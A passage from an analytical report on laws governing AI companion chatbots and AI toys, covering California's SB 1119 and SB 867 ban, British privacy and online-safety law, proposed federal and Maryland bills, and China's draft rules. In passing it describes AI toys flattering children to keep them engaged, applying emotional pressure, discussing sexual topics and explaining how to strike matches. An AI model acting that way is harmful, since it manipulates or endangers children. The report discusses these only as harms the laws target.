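SB 1119 is strongest on emotional pressure, where safety agencies have the least evidence and the weakest powers. Under the law, the template prompt that told FoloToy's "Companion Bunny" to praise the child often would need rewriting. The law is weaker on physical dangers such as matches. A child can sue over failures to control the listed behaviors but not over a poor risk assessment, so the family of a burned child would have to rely on a public prosecutor or ordinary product liability.

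An operator must do the risk assessment before launching a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. Substantial modification includes any update that materially changes the chatbot's performance, so swapping the foundation model in a toy bear would often qualify. This rule is better than the CPSC's retesting duty, which a new model normally doesn't trigger. Operators must also commission an independent audit by 2029. Mattel would have to meet that deadline, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million, which include most makers of AI toys, are exempt until 2032.

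California's *AB 1064* (2025), a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed that year, would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior. Any product built on a foundation model would struggle to pass that test, because a rare bad reply is always foreseeable. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures, which a company can take, but a court will have to decide how many failures are consistent with them.

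SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in some protections for children. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when most Californian laws signed this year take effect, but most of its own duties start on 1 July. In between, neither law would require companies to give children break reminders, although the suicide protocol would remain. California's separate ban on chatbot toys should keep many AI teddy bears off sale while it lasts, so SB 1119 will probably matter most for phone apps, general assistants and companions sold to older users.

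SB 1119 could also face a First Amendment challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and a company could argue that limits on a chatbot's flattery are also limits on speech. The time limits and memory settings are safer from such a challenge because they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

### British privacy and online-safety law

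Britain's Children's Code explains how data-protection law applies to online services that children are likely to use, even if not made for them. It can therefore cover a shopping app on a family tablet without proof that the company knew a child was using it. A company that ignores the code risks breaking the underlying law, which carries fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a service relies on consent, a parent must give it for children under 13.

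Under the code's standard for connected toys, makers should explain clearly, before purchase and during setup, how the toy uses personal data, and should avoid collecting data passively. A toy that listens all the time would be hard to justify. Under the code, companies also should not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing. That might cover a toy that used a child's past conversations to persuade the child to keep playing, though a regulator would need evidence of harm. In this respect the code comes closer than COPPA to governing what a toy says.

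The Online Safety Act 2023 deals directly with harmful content, but its main duties fall on search engines and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, said in 2024 that it covers a chatbot if users can share the chatbot's output with others on the service, or if the chatbot searches several websites. A toy bear that answers privately and only from its model is normally outside the Act. It might be covered if the maker let it look up answers on the internet, even if that made the answers more accurate.

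In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. That would help with the worst material, such as AI-generated images of child abuse, but it would not stop a toy bear from explaining how to strike a match, because the explanation is legal.

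## Laws written for AI toys: bans, pauses and special rules

Since January 2026, American legislators have also proposed laws specifically about AI toys, ranging from a study to a permanent ban. California has enacted a four-year ban, which *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes as the first in the country.

### California's four-year ban

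Padilla introduced SB 867 on 5 January 2026. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its main rule bars anyone from manufacturing, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possessing one with intent to sell it, or offering one to a retailer. Because legislators did not pass the bill as an urgent measure, the rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for Christmas 2026. It expires on 1 January 2031.

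Families may keep the toys they own, but the law gives them no right to a refund. The rule applies to any "person", so a parent who resells a used AI bear online would also break it.

The first version of the bill contained no penalty. In February Padilla moved the rule into the part of California law that SB 243 had created, so SB 243's remedies now apply. Someone who suffers an "injury in fact" can seek a court order, lawyers' fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A company that sold 10,000 bears at $99 would take in $990,000 but could owe $10 million if every buyer sued and each sale counted as a violation. Buyers would first have to show an injury, and no court has decided whether paying for an illegal toy is enough.

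The state can also enforce the law if legislators provide the money. According to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis, enforcement would cost the state Justice Department up to $850,000 a year, for one lawyer, one investigator, one technology specialist and one legal secretary. California treats the sale of a toy contaminated with a toxic substance more severely, as a misdemeanor.

Legislators changed the age limit twice. The January version covered products for children aged 12 or younger, the same group that federal testing rules protect. Legislators raised the limit to under 18 on 23 February, then lowered it to under 16 on 27 August, four days before the final votes.

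An amendment on 13 August may have mattered more. Until then, the bill defined a toy as any "product designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children's play. The final law covers a "physical product designed, marketed, or manufactured" for that purpose. Adding "physical" excluded apps, and adding "marketed" makes it harder for a company to escape the ban by claiming that it never meant a plush bear for children.

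### Which products the ban covers

A product has to be a toy and include a companion chatbot. The table applies both tests to six products.

| Product | Physical product for play by under-16s? | Companion chatbot? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plush bear that converses freely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Household smart speaker | No | Possibly | No |
| Tutoring robot that plays games and acts as a friend | Usually | Yes | Probably |
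| Chatbot app on a tablet | No | Possibly | No |
| Downloaded video game with a talking character | No | Yes, unless the character can discuss only the game | No |
| Supermarket assistant | No | No, if used only for customer service | No |

A toy bear that tells a child it loves her is probably still banned even if its maker removes its memory so that it cannot sustain a relationship. The law's definition mentions sustaining a relationship only after the word "including", which normally introduces examples, not requirements. The exclusion for smart speakers supports the same reading, because it covers only speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to provoke an emotional response. The second condition would be pointless if a lack of memory were enough to escape the definition.

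The smart-speaker exclusion could matter for a speaker with cartoon ears and children's games. That product might well count as a toy, and it would stay legal only if its replies were dry and factual.

Tutoring robots are the most disputed case. The law has no exclusion for education, so the ban would cover a robot sold as a friend, such as Miko 3, even if it also gave spelling lessons. It would not cover a device that drills multiplication and can't chat, since that device meets no social need. California's pediatricians wrote, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that the bill does not prohibit educational technologies, but this is not true of all of them.

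The same chatbot character can now be illegal in a plush toy and legal in a tablet app, which California's other new chatbot law, SB 1119, will restrict but not ban. Some products combine a toy with an app, like the doll My Friend Cayla, which spoke through a phone app. The maker of such a doll could argue that it doesn't "include" a chatbot because the chatbot is somewhere else. Most AI toys rely on a model on a remote server, so under that reading the ban would cover almost nothing. A silent bear sold with a code for a chatbot app is probably legal.

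The law excludes a video game only if its character cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, or hold a conversation about anything outside the game. A maker that uses a foundation model could rarely guarantee that. The ban doesn't cover downloaded games anyway, because they are not physical. But a game on a cartridge is a physical product for play, so the law, read literally, could ban the cartridge version of a game and allow the download. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

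Makers who want to keep selling in California could return to scripted replies, though a scripted toy is much safer legally if it remembers nothing. Writers supplied all of Hello Barbie's lines, but the doll could store details from a conversation and mention them weeks later. A lawyer could argue that a doll like that gives adaptive, human-like responses and sustains a relationship.

### A permanent federal ban and a federal study

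Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, introduced the AI Children's Toy Safety Act on 20 April 2026. In his office's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026), he cites concerns about privacy, addictive play and explicit content from models trained on adults' data. He also points to the model developers' own age limits.

The ban in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8382* (2026) would start 180 days after enactment and have no end date. It would cover toys for children 12 or younger and "child care articles", which under existing federal law include products that help small children sleep or eat. A crib soother that answered a toddler's questions would therefore be illegal.

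Moore's definition of a chatbot is broader than California's. It covers any technology that uses AI or machine learning to hold interactive conversations, and it doesn't exclude scripted replies. Hello Barbie would probably be illegal under it, because software had to recognise the child's speech before choosing a line. That would rule out scripted conversation, the easiest design to test.

The bill would be easier to enforce than any attempt to stretch the existing statute. A violation would count as a violation of the Consumer Product Safety Act, so the CPSC would enforce it. An inspector would only have to establish that the toy contained a chatbot, which is as simple as checking for a forbidden chemical, so the agency would not need the authority over psychological harm that it now disclaims.

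Senators Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, have proposed a much milder bill, the U.S. Senate's *Children’s Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), which would ban nothing. It would require the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to begin a study of AI toys within six months of enactment. The study would cover physical, mental, emotional and social injury, what children learn from the toys, and how many parents use the controls. Within two years the FTC and the CPSC would have to send Congress a joint plan with recommendations on legislation, standards, labelling and independent reviews.

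The Duckworth-Murkowski definitions are more careful than Moore's or California's. They exclude scripted replies, shopping assistants and educational products that can't converse outside a fixed curriculum. But the exclusion for chatbots designed to refer users to professionals or emergency services looks too wide, because a toy maker could claim it by adding a line telling children to call for help.

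### Maryland's rulebook

Maryland legislators tried to regulate AI toys without banning them. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026) would require a company to assess each toy's foreseeable risks before selling it, once a year afterwards, and again after any significant change to its AI. The company would also have to publish its test results in plain language. A panel in the attorney general's office would audit toys independently. No one could market a toy as an emotional companion or a substitute for a parent.

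This would fix several weaknesses in ordinary toy law. A new foundation model would usually trigger a new assessment, and parents could read the company's findings. The label would disclose that the toy uses AI.

The rules on content are harder to defend. A toy "may not" communicate anything sexual, violent, discriminatory or otherwise inappropriate for a child, and the penalty is up to $50,000 per violation plus a mandatory recall. The bill sets no tolerated failure rate. If 1,000 bears in Maryland each held four conversations a day and one conversation in 10,000 went wrong, there would be 146 bad conversations a year. If each counted as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $7.3 million, so even a company with an unusually good toy could go bankrupt. It is also unclear whether the ban on "violent" content would let a bear tell the story of Little Red Riding Hood, and the ban would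 be open to the First Amendment objection that defeated California's law on violent video games.

The privacy rules in Maryland's bill would in effect ban most of the AI toys now on sale, which may be more than its sponsors intended. A company could not "sell, lease, or otherwise transfer" a child's data, including recorded speech, to a third party, and the bill has no exception for suppliers. A bear that sends a child's words to OpenAI or to a speech service would seem to break that rule with every question. Parents would also have to be able to turn off data collection without disabling the toy's main features, which is impossible if the bear converses through a server. Only a company that ran its own model, probably on a chip inside the toy, could comply easily.

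The bill sets no age limit for "child", and it covers any product that uses machine learning and is "primarily used by" a child. It might therefore cover some tablets and paid apps that California does not.

### Where each proposal stands

| Measure | What it would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 867 | Bans toys with companion chatbots until 2031 | Signed 10 September 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
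| Maryland House Bill 1261 | Requires safety assessments, content limits and audits | Committee hearing scheduled for 3 March 2026; no later action by the end of June |
| Moore's House bill | Bans toys and child care articles with chatbots permanently | Referred to committee 20 April 2026 |
| Duckworth and Murkowski's Senate bill | Orders a study and a joint plan | Passed committee 5 August 2026 |

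Maryland's legislature finished its annual session in April and doesn't carry bills over, so the sponsors would have to start again. Legisletter's *H.R. 8382* (2026) listed no cosponsor for Moore's bill among the 54 members of the House committee that must consider it. The Senate bill went from introduction to committee approval in a week, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026). Both federal bills lapse if they don't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

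The Canadian Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) reports that proposals in New York could affect toys and that a growing number of states have general laws on companion chatbots.

### China and Britain

China, where most AI toys come from, has proposed regulating the chatbot instead of the toy. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, a provider would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. It would also need a special mode for minors, and would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

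This avoids California's problem of treating a plush toy and an app differently. But the draft covered only services offered to the public in China, so it would not protect a child in another country who talked to an exported toy bear.

Britain has no law specifically on AI toys. The 52 MPs and peers whose letter Mortimer describes want ministers to use their existing powers. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, ministers can prohibit unsafe goods without the usual consultation if the need is urgent and the regulations last no more than 12 months. A temporary ban could therefore come much faster than California's did.

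In 1989 ministers used the Act to ban oral snuff because of the risk of mouth cancer, although most of the expected harm in Britain had not yet happened. The American manufacturer went to court, and the judges accepted that the Act allowed the ban but quashed it because ministers had not disclosed the expert advice behind it. Ministers imposed a new ban in 1992. They would face the same demand for evidence if they banned AI toys, and the evidence, mostly adult testers' recordings, is much thinner than it was for tobacco. Northern Ireland would also complicate a ban because it still follows EU toy law, which generally protects the free sale of compliant toys.

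Ministers have good grounds for stopping the sale of toys whose sellers can't produce a safety assessment that covers conversation. An order banning every talking toy, including any that had passed serious testing, would be harder to defend.

### Does a pause give anyone time to write standards?

Supporters of SB 867 want time to develop safety rules, and don't argue that AI toys can never be safe. Padilla says the law "hits the pause button" so that legislators can get protections right. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored it, says the four years will let policymakers and experts develop safety standards. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November similarly invokes the precautionary principle and objects to withdrawing toys "one at a time after harm is found", according to its letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys*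 (2026).

The precautionary argument is reasonable for AI toys because a three-year-old can't judge a toy's advice, no agency tests what the toy says, and a child loses little by having a bear that doesn't talk. Removing toys one at a time has also worked badly, because sellers put removed toys back on sale under new listings.

The argument about time is much weaker, because SB 867 does not require anyone to write a standard. It names no agency, orders no study and sets no deadline before 2031. The four posts the Justice Department asked for are for enforcement. The ban expires on 1 January 2031 whether or not a standard exists, and the same bears could go back on sale that day.

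Someone else might do the work, though ASTM seems to have no public draft yet. European standards for high-risk AI could be ready before 2031, and California could borrow from them. Regulators should also learn something about testing chatbots that children use from SB 1119's risk assessments and audits. If the Duckworth-Murkowski bill became law at the start of 2027, the joint plan would be due at the start of 2029, leaving two years to turn recommendations into rules. But the bill sets no deadline for the study, so the plan might be finished before the study is.

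Congress designed a better pause in 2008, when it temporarily banned three phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, from toys that young children can put in their mouths. The same law required the CPSC to appoint an expert panel with a deadline and to issue a final rule within 180 days of the panel's report. The panel reported late, in 2014, and the agency's final rule in 2017 made one ban permanent and lifted the other two.

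That pause led to a decision on each chemical, and two of the decisions favored the manufacturers. The rule took effect about nine years after the ban began, even though laboratory studies were already available and a panel had been assigned to review them. California has allowed four years for a harder subject and has not appointed anyone to study it.

### The critics' case

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made the fullest case against the bill in March, when it still covered products for anyone under 18. Its *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that a ban only postpones the safety question, and that legislators in 2031 will be "no closer to a framework than they are today". This is a fair criticism of the text of SB 867. But postponement has some value, because fewer children will talk to badly made toys in the meantime,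 and the models available in 2031 will probably follow a maker's instructions more reliably than today's.

Reason also warns that the industry will be short of investment when the ban ends. That seems exaggerated, since only about one in nine Americans live in California and companies can keep selling elsewhere. Sales in other states would also provide useful evidence if someone collected it. The ban is a bigger problem for researchers, because it covers manufacturing as well as selling and has no exception for science. Read literally, it would stop a California university from building an AI toy to study how children play with it.

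The foundation's best argument is that a ban gives companies no incentive to make companion chatbots in toys safer, because a bear with excellent filters is as illegal as a bear with none. Makers can comply only by removing the feature, either by scripting the toy's replies or by making the toy too limited to act as a friend. Those are real options that Reason does not discuss, but they give a company no reason to improve free conversation.

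According to Reason, California's toy law normally identifies hazards and sets limits instead of banning whole categories. American law does occasionally ban a category, as when the CPSC banned lawn darts in 1988. But by then children had died, and no safeguard could have made a heavy metal spike safe to throw in a garden, whereas nobody yet knows how safe a good AI toy could be.

The August amendments addressed part of the criticism about education. Reason had warned that the ban would cover tutoring tools and learning platforms, most of which are software. Physical tutoring robots could still be banned. Legislators could fix that by copying the Duckworth-Murkowski exclusion for products that can't converse outside a curriculum, a limit that a laboratory could at least begin to test.

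The California Retailers Association asked legislators to make shops liable only if they "knowingly" sold a banned toy, but legislators did not add the word. A shop can therefore be liable for selling a chatbot bear that it thought was an ordinary musical one. This is a modest burden for a large retailer, which can ask the supplier whether a toy contains a chatbot or switch it on for a minute to find out. It is a heavier burden for a charity shop with a box of donated plush animals. A defense for sellers who had made reasonable checks would have been fairer than the association's version, which would have given shops a reason not to check.

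The Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that campaigns against excessive litigation, objected that the definition of a toy is too broad and would invite lawsuits. The boundary cases partly support this objection. Still, a judge can decide whether a product contains a companion chatbot much more easily than whether its conversation is safe, so the ban should lead to fewer disputes than Maryland's content rules would have.

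Newsom had made a version of the critics' argument himself. In 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill on children's chatbots, objecting that it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products and that adolescents need to learn to use AI. A year later he signed SB 867, a total ban for toys. The two decisions are compatible, since SB 867 doesn't restrict the ordinary chatbots that teenagers can learn from, and young children don't need AI toys to prepare for working life.

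### Industry standards instead of a ban

The CPSC would instead let industry write standards, in keeping with its view that the agency's job is physical safety. This answers the objection about incentives, because a company that met the standard could sell its toy. It also requires no new Act of Congress.

ASTM has no deadline for finishing a standard, and companies that already sell AI toys gain little from one that some of their products would fail. A standard limited to physical hazards would also leave out sexual talk and emotional pressure, which are among the main reasons legislators in California and Maryland acted.

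A ban could give companies the strong incentive they now lack to help write a standard for AI toys, if it were lifted only for toys that met the standard. California could amend SB 867 so that a toy becomes legal once an independent laboratory has found that its conversation meets a state-approved standard. As the law stands, companies only have to wait until 2031.
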